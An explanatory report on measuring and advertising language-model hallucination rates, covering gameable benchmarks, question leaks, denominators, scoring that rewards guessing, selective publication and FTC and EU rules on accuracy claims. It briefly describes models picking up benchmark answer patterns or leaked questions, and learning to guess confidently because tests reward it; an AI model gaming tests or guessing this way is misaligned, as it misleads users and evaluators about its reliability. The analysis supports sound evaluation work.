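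### Tests that a trivial rule can pass

A program with no factual knowledge can score well on some older hallucination tests. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja (2025) showed this for two widely used tests.

HaluEval contains pairs of true and hallucinated answers, and the task is to tell which is which. In the question-answering part, the true answers come from an existing dataset and are usually a few words long. ChatGPT wrote the false ones, mostly as longer phrases or full sentences. Labeling every answer above a certain length a hallucination, without reading the question, is right more than 90% of the time. A company could therefore advertise "over 90% accuracy on HaluEval" for a detector that had only learned to flag long answers.

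TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as those about cracking your knuckles. In the original multiple-choice version, the wording of the options often reveals the right answer. Turner and Kurzeja built a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks on the options, that picked the right one about 80% of the time without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new multiple-choice version that avoids this weakness.

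A model with a high TruthfulQA score may have picked up such patterns in training without anyone intending to cheat, and it may also have learned the facts. The score doesn't show whether a model relied on the patterns or the facts, so a rise from 70% to 80% on the original version is very weak evidence that a model has become more truthful. Testers could easily publish the score of a trivial rule next to the models' scores, and readers have reason to be suspicious of a classification test that omits this comparison.

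### Have the questions leaked?

If a model has seen a test's questions and answers in training, its score reflects what it memorised rather than how much it knows in general. Test makers usually guard against this by publishing a few questions and keeping the rest private. A model that has trained on the published questions should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones.

Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

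This rules out the possibility that the public questions are generally easier or harder than the private ones, so an outsider who can only run the public set should get a fair estimate of a model's score. It is much weaker evidence about leaks, because the public questions in version 1.1 were new and models that were already finished had little opportunity to train on them. The comparison will become a useful test for leaks when the firm repeats it on models trained after October.

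Even then, it would be better at detecting widespread leaks than cheating by a single developer. If the public set is a tenth of the test, as it was in version 1, it has 300 questions. A model that got 60% right and 20% wrong would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way on its public net score, so one developer could gain several points from leaked answers without being noticed.

The comparison also can't confirm the score of 57 that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic used the older public questions, which may have been in the model's training data. When Artificial Analysis published those questions in November 2025, models did about as well on them as on the full set, according to Jackson and colleagues. Running Mythos 5.1 on the old private questions too would therefore show whether the public ones had leaked into its training data.

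Private questions are safer, and Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40% in September to make the index harder to game. But the tester still has to send the questions to the developer's servers to run the model. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could in principle keep the questions and look up the answers.

### Mistakes on the leaderboard

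Published numbers are sometimes wrong. In early 2026, the AA-Omniscience leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus as tied for the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 0%. Their launch article from November 2025 had put Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%.

The 0% was almost certainly a display error. Neither model appeared in the data behind the page's charts, so the site had probably turned a missing value into a zero. Readers could have caught this from Claude 4.1 Opus's net score of 4.8 in the test's first results. A model that never answers wrongly has a net score equal to its accuracy, so Claude 4.1 Opus would have answered only 4.8% of the questions correctly. Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller Google model, scored 7.8%. A hallucination rate of 48% and the same net score imply an accuracy of about 36%, which is much more believable. The error was gone from a later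 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which listed a Grok model as having the lowest rate.

The August leaderboard gave the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. That looks strange, but it could well be correct if the model usually declined to answer. The launch article contained a smaller error, giving Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as 28% in one paragraph and 26% in another. The firm's later data support 26%.

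Developers' pages change as well. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by the following evening it had changed several of the benchmark results in the announcement, raising some of them, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Correcting errors is better than leaving them, but two people who quote the same launch post a day apart may now cite different figures. Anyone who wants to check a claim later should save dated copies of the announcement and the leaderboard.

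## Why the developer's number and the outside number differ

Grading mistakes can shift a hallucination rate by about ten points, but developers' figures and outside figures often differ by much more. Most of the remaining gap comes from testers' choices, such as which fraction to report, which prompts to use and whether the model may search. Some of these choices can more than double a figure, while others hardly change it.

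### The same answers with a different denominator

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes SimpleQA results without web access, so anyone can apply another tester's formula to them. The card doesn't give the denominator of its hallucination rate. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* includes results for two of the same models with their abstention rates, and each model's shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%. The hallucination rate must therefore be wrong answers as a share of all questions.

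The last column of this table uses the AA-Omniscience formula. SimpleQA has no category for partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions (OpenAI's rate) | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 46% | about 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
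| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

Changing the formula alone more than doubles the rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking's 40% rate as a slight improvement on o3. Under the other formula, the same answers give a rate of 89%, which looks as bad as the 86% GPT-5.5 later got on AA-Omniscience.

The denominator can also change the reported size of an improvement. Between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers fell by 65% as a share of all questions but by only 28% as a share of answers given. A claim of "65% fewer hallucinations" would be true, but mainly because the newer model declined to answer about half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. The nano model beats gpt-5-thinking on both OpenAI's rate and the AA-Omniscience rate, even though about three quarters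 of its answers were wrong.

Rankings of rival companies can flip too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran SimpleQA on four developers' models. Their scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly and about 28% wrongly, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly and about 30% wrongly. Gemini gave slightly fewer wrong answers, but on the AA-Omniscience formula its rate would be well over 90% and Claude's about 48%. (The 71% is also close to the 72.1% that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the researchers who measured it work or worked at OpenAI, so this is decent support for Google's claim.)

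Using the wrong denominator can produce impossible numbers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, which is about 40% of all the questions.

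### Prompts that an older model got wrong

OpenAI's user-flagged prompts, like some of Anthropic's, can make a new model look better than it is because an older model has already failed on them. The size of this bias depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap and on which model produced the flagged answers.

Suppose an old model and a new model each get 100 of the same 1,000 prompts wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that the old model got wrong, the new model will fail on just 50 of them. The new model seems to have halved the error rate because the test leaves out the 50 prompts that only it got wrong.

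| Prompts in the test | Old model wrong | New model wrong | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| The 100 that the old model got wrong | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The same 100, with fresh answers from the old model | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 that a third, earlier model got wrong | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The third row assumes that the old model doesn't repeat a quarter of its errors when asked again. The fourth assumes that both models repeat half of the earlier model's errors. The bias therefore shrinks when the tester collects fresh answers from the old model, and it can disappear when the prompts come from a model that isn't in the comparison. It also shrinks when the two models make mostly the same mistakes. If both failed 90 of the same prompts instead of 50, the apparent reduction in the second row would be only 10%.

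OpenAI says the flagged conversations behind its GPT-5.5 result came from users of "our prior models", but doesn't name those models. The comparison with GPT-5.4 could be quite biased if most of the conversations came from GPT-5.4, but might not be biased at all if most came from GPT-4o.

The bias from using flagged prompts probably explains little of the advertised improvement. If flagging strongly favoured newer models, those prompts should have produced the largest gains. In OpenAI's other results, however, GPT-5.5 Instant improved less on flagged prompts (37.3%) than on high-stakes ones (52.5%), and in August, GPT-5.6 Luna improved by about 30% on both the flagged prompts and the factuality-heavy set.

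Flagging also affects which kinds of errors are in the sample, though this is harder to measure. Users can only report errors they notice, so the flagged set probably contains too many obvious errors and too few that users rarely check, such as wrong dates or doses.

Outside testers also choose hard questions, and there is a theoretical reason to expect high error rates on obscure facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and a co-author at Georgia Tech, argues that if a model is trained only to predict text, its error rate on facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. It would rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but a test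 of specialist facts will still produce far more errors than a sample of everyday questions.

### Search, reasoning effort and answer length

On short questions, turning search on or off can matter more than anything else. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong. With search, GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1%, so it got at most 5% wrong, an eightfold difference for essentially the same model. Search helps much less on harder questions, such as HalluHard's.

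Search therefore probably explains much of the gap between closed-book error rates and the single-digit rates that OpenAI has reported for ordinary ChatGPT prompts. But this explanation applies only to products that use search. OpenAI notes that browsing is on by default in ChatGPT, but that many requests through its API, the programming interface other companies use to build on its models, don't use it. The closed-book figures are more relevant to a company that builds a help desk on the API without search than to a ChatGPT user.

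Reasoning effort explains less of the difference, at least among the higher settings. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5 at five effort levels, and the 86% comes from the highest, "xhigh", so too little reasoning effort doesn't explain the model's guessing. Its accuracy was 57% at xhigh and 56% one level down, according to the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues created. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh on a September copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Using some reasoning rather than none can matter much more, as it did for GPT-5.2 on HalluHard's legal questions.

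Answer length has no effect on tests where the answer is a single name or date, but it can change how models rank on tests of long answers. OpenAI now adjusts for length on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, because long answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,222 characters on average, so its score dropped from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5's dropped from 63.1 to 57.7, which put it ahead of GPT-5.1.

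OpenAI describes no adjustment for response length in the GPT-5.5 card's hallucination results, where longer responses count against a model in the response-level rate.

### The product around the model

A product name can cover several models. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, a router selected the model that answered each question, and smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit. On SimpleQA without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and the mini version answered 22%. An auditor who typed enough questions into ChatGPT to reach the limit could have tested both models without knowing it.

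A model can also change while keeping the same name. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly when OpenAI released the test in 2024, and 44% in the GPT-5 system card, for which OpenAI used the latest versions of older models. Artificial Analysis handles this better than most by putting a date in the model's name, as in *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)*. OpenAI made its 52.5% claim in May, so a test of the June version would measure a slightly different model.

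Even when the test and the model's name match, careful measurements can differ by several percentage points. OpenAI's card reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Kalai and colleagues tested what should be the same model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and got 16.0% correct, 20.8% incorrect and 63.2% abstentions. With 4,326 questions, chance can't explain differences that large, so they probably come from the default settings, the grader or a change in the model.

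Some products, including Claude Fable 5.1, also send certain questions to a fallback model. Fable 5.1 scored 46 on the November AA-Omniscience leaderboard, against the 57 that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. The newer, harder questions in the November version can't explain the gap, because Fable 5.1 scored only 43 in September, before the questions changed, according to Artificial Analysis.

Use of the fallback model can't easily explain the 14-point gap either. If Fable sent 10% of the questions to an older model that scored 30 points lower, its score would drop by 3 points, so it would have to send nearly half the questions to lose 14. With 600 public questions, the sampling margin on Anthropic's figure is about 6 points either way. Anthropic doesn't name its grader, which may have been more lenient. The model may also have seen the public questions in training, since Artificial Analysis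 (2025) released them to help developers build more reliable models. These causes could add up to 14 points, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

The software that connects a model to a test can greatly affect scores on tasks with many steps. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of coping with unfamiliar environments, in OpenAI's announcement but 63% in the organiser's standard set-up, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Closed-book questions need very little such software, so it is unlikely to cause differences in factuality scores unless the model can search.

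### How scoring and instructions change guessing

In their 2025 paper, the OpenAI and Georgia Tech researchers also offer a reason why models guess so much. Most tests count only correct answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, they will get models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contained hallucinations.

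A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
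|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. The researchers add an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question, and they apply it in the mainstream tests instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high.

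The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice, then compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 would lose 7 points on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, though most people would call the change an improvement. If the score were correct answers minus wrong ones, it would rise from 5 to 28.

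The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 how they would score errors and abstentions, its net score rose from 5 to 18 without the two-answer method. Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Under their scoring, a guess improved the expected score only if it had more than a 50% chance of being right. Two testers with the same questions and the same formula could publish net scores more than ten points apart if only one of them explained the scoring to the model. Instructing GPT-5-mini to make its best guess raised its correct answers from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, or almost ten extra errors for each extra correct answer.

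This is strong evidence that scoring by accuracy penalises caution, but weaker evidence that it is why today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers optimise for headline scores throughout development, which is plausible, but they didn't observe any developer rejecting a more cautious model for that reason. They also report that the two-answer method helps under every stated penalty, but at a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers.

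The argument also doesn't easily explain why developers differ, since they all face the same leaderboards. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7. Google's rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with accuracy at about 55% for both. Google evidently found a way to reduce guessing without losing accuracy, while the popular tests still rewarded guesses. A developer therefore can't blame a high rate entirely on other people's benchmarks, especially since it chooses which ones to train for and advertise.

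Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test with an open rubric is less like ordinary use. They also note that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstained ignores hedges such as "I would guess", and treats a wrong acronym and a wrong elevator capacity as equally bad unless the tester sets different penalties.

### Publishing the best results

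A developer can also mislead by choosing which accurate results to publish. Suppose it tests a new model on several sets of prompts, and the true reduction in errors is 40% on each, but the measured results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the developer published only the best result, it would report a reduction of about 47% on average with three sets and about 52% with ten.

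Differences between prompts can affect the measured result more than chance does. If OpenAI had published only the high-stakes result for GPT-5.6 Luna, the improvement would have looked twice as large as it was on the other two prompt sets. OpenAI came close to this in May, when it gave no figure for its primary prompt set in the GPT-5.5 Instant launch post. It did publish that result in a chart in the system card, but far more people read launch posts.

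Averaging a bad result with others can hide it as effectively as omitting it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, including AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 came first on that index despite its 86% hallucination rate, because hallucination has a small weight in the average.

It is difficult to measure how often developers do this, because outsiders can't count unpublished results. But they can look for tests that a developer used once and then dropped, such as OpenAI's LongFact and FActScore test or Anthropic's questions about made-up theories. Developers often have a good reason to drop a test, for instance because models have become too good at it, so a missing test is worth asking about but doesn't prove concealment.

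Critics can be selective too. GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate was a small improvement on a very bad result. GPT-5.4's rate on the same test was close to 89%, with an accuracy of about 50%, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate*. The Decoder nevertheless wrote that GPT-5.5's rate looked "more like a step backward than a step forward" for a model's ability to admit uncertainty.

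### The GPT-5.5 results side by side

OpenAI's claims about the GPT-5.5 models seem to contradict the outside results mainly because people compare figures that measure different things.

| Results that seem to conflict | Source of the difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely" to be correct, but its responses contain an error only 3% less often | Definition: claims or responses |
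| GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86%, but answered only 37% of the questions wrongly | Definition: questions not answered correctly, or all questions |
| GPT-5.5 improved on user-flagged chats, but hallucinates at a rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience | Definition and conditions: a change or a level, on ChatGPT conversations or closed-book expert questions |
| GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer wrong claims, but GPT-5.5 has a rate of 86% | Different models, as well as definition and conditions |
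| GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4, but much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 | Different comparisons: a predecessor or a rival |
| GPT-5.5 makes fewer errors on user-flagged chats, but seems to make up more facts on typical ones | Possibly a real conflict |

The most quoted pair of figures, 52.5% and 86%, has the least in common because the figures describe different models and measure different things. The 52.5% is for GPT-5.5 Instant and the 86% is for GPT-5.5. OpenAI deploys Instant at a low reasoning effort, but found that it did worse than the full model on cybersecurity tests even at the highest effort, so the two differ in more than thinking time. The 52.5% is also a change from an older model, while the 86% is GPT-5.5's own rate on AA-Omniscience. The 52.5% could be correct whether Instant's rate on that test was 86% or 30%.

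When the outside test compares the same two models as OpenAI, the results roughly agree. Aigazine's figures for GPT-5.4 narrow the earlier estimate of a 15–21% fall in wrong answers to about 17%. The same improvement lowers the hallucination rate by only about 3%, from 89% to 86%, because that rate has a different denominator.

The developer's result and an outside result conflict only if both tests compare the same two models, use similar prompts and the same tools, measure the same fraction, and reach opposite results. For example, an outside test could contradict the developer's result if it compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial questions, with ChatGPT's usual search tools, and found no reduction in wrong claims.

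The last row of the table comes closest to a real conflict, and both of its results come from OpenAI's own card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that false alarms explain the apparent rise in invented facts, and that they may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. Another possibility is that GPT-5.5 learned to avoid the kinds of mistakes users had already reported while making new ones elsewhere. The published results can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the improvement on flagged prompts overstates the benefit to ordinary users.

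## How regulators treat accuracy claims

Outside testers can rarely repeat a developer's private test, but a regulator can demand the company's evidence. The researchers who audited "hallucination-free" legal research tools could not. American authorities have challenged advertised accuracy rates for AI products in at least two cases. Both ended in settlements with no admission of wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the figures.

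### Pieces: fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General said in a September 2024 press release that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The state's investigation found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

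The advertised rate of less than one severe error per 100,000 omits the unit being counted. If the unit is a summary, a hospital could expect less than one severe error in 100,000 summaries. If it is an individual claim and each summary contains 20, the same rate allows up to one severe error per 5,000 summaries. "Severe" also needs a definition, because a company can lower the rate by classifying more errors as minor.

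A rate that low is also very hard to prove. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support "less than 1 per 100,000", it would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At a minute each, that would take people qualified to read medical records 5,000 hours. An automated grader would be faster, but it would have to catch severe errors very reliably for a count of zero to be strong evidence.

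Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to correctly disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can end it after one. Healthcare Dive reports that, according to the company, the settlement was not financial. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", stands by its hallucination rate, and believes the state's press release misrepresents the agreement.

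The attorney general did not announce a corrected rate, so the case doesn't tell hospitals how often the product was wrong.

### Workado: a real result from the wrong kind of text

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The tool isn't a chatbot, but the dispute was about a familiar problem with accuracy claims, a test result that didn't match how the product was used.

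According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised that its detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and that it worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT.

The 98.3% was the students' result on academic text. They also tested the model on non-academic text, which is what Workado's customers mostly submitted, and published those results. The best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC didn't need to run its own test, because the evidence Workado relied on already contradicted the advertisement.

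But the FTC also misstated the detector's accuracy. Its April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, although the complaint gives that figure only for AI-written texts. The complaint also compares the detector to a coin toss. If the 53.2% figure and the overall accuracy of 74.5% come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the detector must have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, since (95.8 + 53.2) / 2 = 74.5. It would then wrongly flag about 4% of human texts, compared with half for a coin toss. Workado's claim was still far too high, but the FTC's announcement would lead a student worried about a false accusation to overestimate the risk.

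The final order took effect in August 2025 after a 3–0 vote, and contains no fine. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must also keep records of the evidence, including:

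- the test data, and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
- any steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suits the way customers are expected to use the product
- statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which count how many items of each kind the system labelled correctly and incorrectly
- any tests or complaints that call the advertised claim into question.

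These records would supply much of the information missing from OpenAI's announcements. For example, a confusion matrix for OpenAI's grader would show how many errors it missed and how many correct claims it rejected, which the 75% agreement rate doesn't show. The last item would make it harder to publish the best of several results and leave out the others.

However, Workado keeps the records for the FTC, not the public. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed order, describes a further duty to post a statement of the evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. The order mentions such a provision by title but doesn't contain it, and the FTC did not list it among the final terms. It was apparently dropped, which is a pity, because it was the only part that would have let customers judge the evidence for themselves.

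### The evidence has to come first

Both the complaint and the order rest on a long-standing advertising rule. The FTC (1984) affirmed in its policy statement on advertising substantiation that a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before it publishes the claim. Customers assume that a company has grounds for what it advertises, so making a claim without those grounds is deceptive and can break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true.

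How much evidence the FTC requires depends on the claim. If an advertisement contains a phrase such as "tests prove", the company needs at least the support it advertises. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. The company also needs evidence for any claim the advertisement reasonably implies.

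Evidence gathered after a company makes a claim has a limited role. The FTC may drop a case if later evidence proves the claim true, and may use such evidence to judge whether the original support was adequate. But a company can't make up for missing support by running its first proper test after the investigation starts. These limits apply only when the FTC alleges a lack of support. If it alleges that a claim is false, it can use evidence from any date, including an outside benchmark published months later.

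### Would "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" pass?

OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.5 Instant is objective, and the launch post promotes a product, so the rule very probably applies. OpenAI also very probably had some evidence before making the claim, from the test in its system card, and the launch post limits the 52.5% figure to high-stakes prompts. OpenAI is therefore in a much better position than Workado, which had no test of its detector for the advertised use that produced anything close to the advertised result.

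The exact number might be harder to defend. Suppose OpenAI checked 2,000 independent claims from each model, and the older model got 10% of them wrong. A measured reduction of 52.5% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 62%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 250,000 claims per model. "About half" would need far less evidence than "52.5%", and the decimal place adds nothing a user could act on. The FTC might well disregard the difference, since a customer who would choose the product for a 52.5% reduction would probably also choose it for a 45% one.

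Implied claims are the bigger risk. A reasonable reader could take the launch post to mean that ChatGPT makes half as many errors in general, or that its medical answers are now safe to rely on. OpenAI's high-stakes test supports neither claim. OpenAI's wording guards against the first reading, but a company that built a medical help desk on OpenAI's models and advertised "52.5% fewer hallucinations" would be leaving that wording out. If OpenAI's test used web search and the help desk didn't, the company would be repeating Workado's mistake. The possible harm from a wrong medical answer would also be a reason to demand stronger evidence.

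The 86% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-5.5 would be of little use in such a case, because GPT-5.5 is a different model. A regulator would need the raw answers from OpenAI's test, or a new comparison of the same two models.

The reasonable-basis rule doesn't require a company to publish its evidence or the error rate it started from. Neither does the FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising*, which covers comparisons between rival brands and holds them to the same standard as any other advertising. OpenAI would have to disclose the baseline only if leaving it out misled people. Both American cases concerned an absolute rate, so they give little guidance on when leaving out a baseline would be misleading.

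The public also may not learn that the FTC has examined a claim. Under the 1984 policy, it asks individual companies for their evidence privately and rarely announces an investigation before it is over. The absence of a case against OpenAI is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has checked the 52.5% figure.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026, following an executive order from President Trump, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which mainly addresses ideological distortion rather than error. The FTC argued that companies may be deceiving customers if they distort a system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological goals, and that a state law requiring such distortion may be invalid. Commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments by July 31.

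The FTC's proposal treats hallucinations separately. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC does not consider hallucinations a legal problem "in and of themselves" when they result from technical limits, but that misrepresenting how likely they are could still be deceptive. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the same applies to misrepresenting their frequency. The proposal would therefore keep the rule behind the Workado case and apply it explicitly to hallucination rates.

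It would also leave a developer free to sell a model that is often wrong, as long as the developer doesn't mislead people about the errors. Publishing a specific hallucination rate creates a claim that the FTC can challenge, while staying silent mostly doesn't. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer silence or a vague claim of "improved factuality", although customers would learn more from a number with a stated margin of error.

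The line between a technical limit and a design choice is not always clear. Developers can train a model to abstain more often, and Google greatly reduced guessing between two Gemini models with almost no change in accuracy. If a developer left a model prone to guessing because guesses raise its benchmark scores, a critic could argue that the developer put an undisclosed aim ahead of the user's interests. That argument would extend the proposal well beyond its examples, which concern deliberate steering, and the motive would be hard to prove.

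How the proposal treats disclaimers could matter more in practice. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), from another law firm, reports that the FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. For hidden steering, the FTC would not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service. If it took the same approach to hallucination claims, a small notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would not make up for a prominent, misleading accuracy figure.

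### What the European Union requires

American law mostly regulates accuracy claims that companies choose to make, whereas the EU's AI Act will require some companies to state an accuracy level. Under Article 15, a provider of a "high-risk" system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. For a system that reads job applications, these might include an unusual format or language.

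The Act doesn't set a minimum score or choose the metric. Two providers could declare "95% accuracy" after very different tests, though each would have to name what it measured. Technical standards are supposed to help turn these general duties into specific procedures, but they weren't ready in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this delay as part of the reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

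The postponement is now law. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as those for screening job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products, such as some medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

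Until then, the duty to declare accuracy has no practical force. Even afterwards, it will not cover most launch claims about chatbots. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it a legal question. A company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-6.2 will normally have to declare the tool's accuracy, and OpenAI's own hallucination figures may be of little help in doing so.

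Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. For the most capable models, the documentation must include evaluation results and methods. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish it.

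The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models concentrates on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, and does not include ordinary factual errors among them. A developer can therefore comply with the Act and the code while announcing "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" from a private test, without giving the starting rate or sample size. To challenge the figure, a European authority would have to show under general consumer law that the claim, or what it left out, misled people.

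## What a checkable claim must disclose

A developer can satisfy a regulator with evidence that the public never sees. For anyone else to check a factuality claim, the developer would have to publish about a dozen facts along with it. Most of these are settings and counts that the developer already needed to run the test, so publishing them would take little extra work.

| What to disclose | What can go wrong without it |
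|---|---|
| Exact version of each model, test date, reasoning effort and instructions | Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use under one name |
| Number of prompts, how the developer chose them, and a sample | A new model looks better on prompts that its predecessor failed |
| Whether the developer also used the prompts in training | The model may have learned to avoid only these mistakes |
| Tools, and how often each model used them | GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate fell by about 31% with search but by under 6% without it |
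| Formula for the rate | The same SimpleQA answers give gpt-5-thinking a rate of 40% or 89% |
| Counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers | A net score of 57 fits any hallucination rate |
| Claims per answer | A model can get fewer claims wrong but make errors in more of its answers |
| Grader's version, instructions and measured errors | A change of grader can look like a change in the model |
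| The older model's own error rate | "52.5% fewer" could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 2% to 0.95% |
| Confidence interval | Chance can look like progress |
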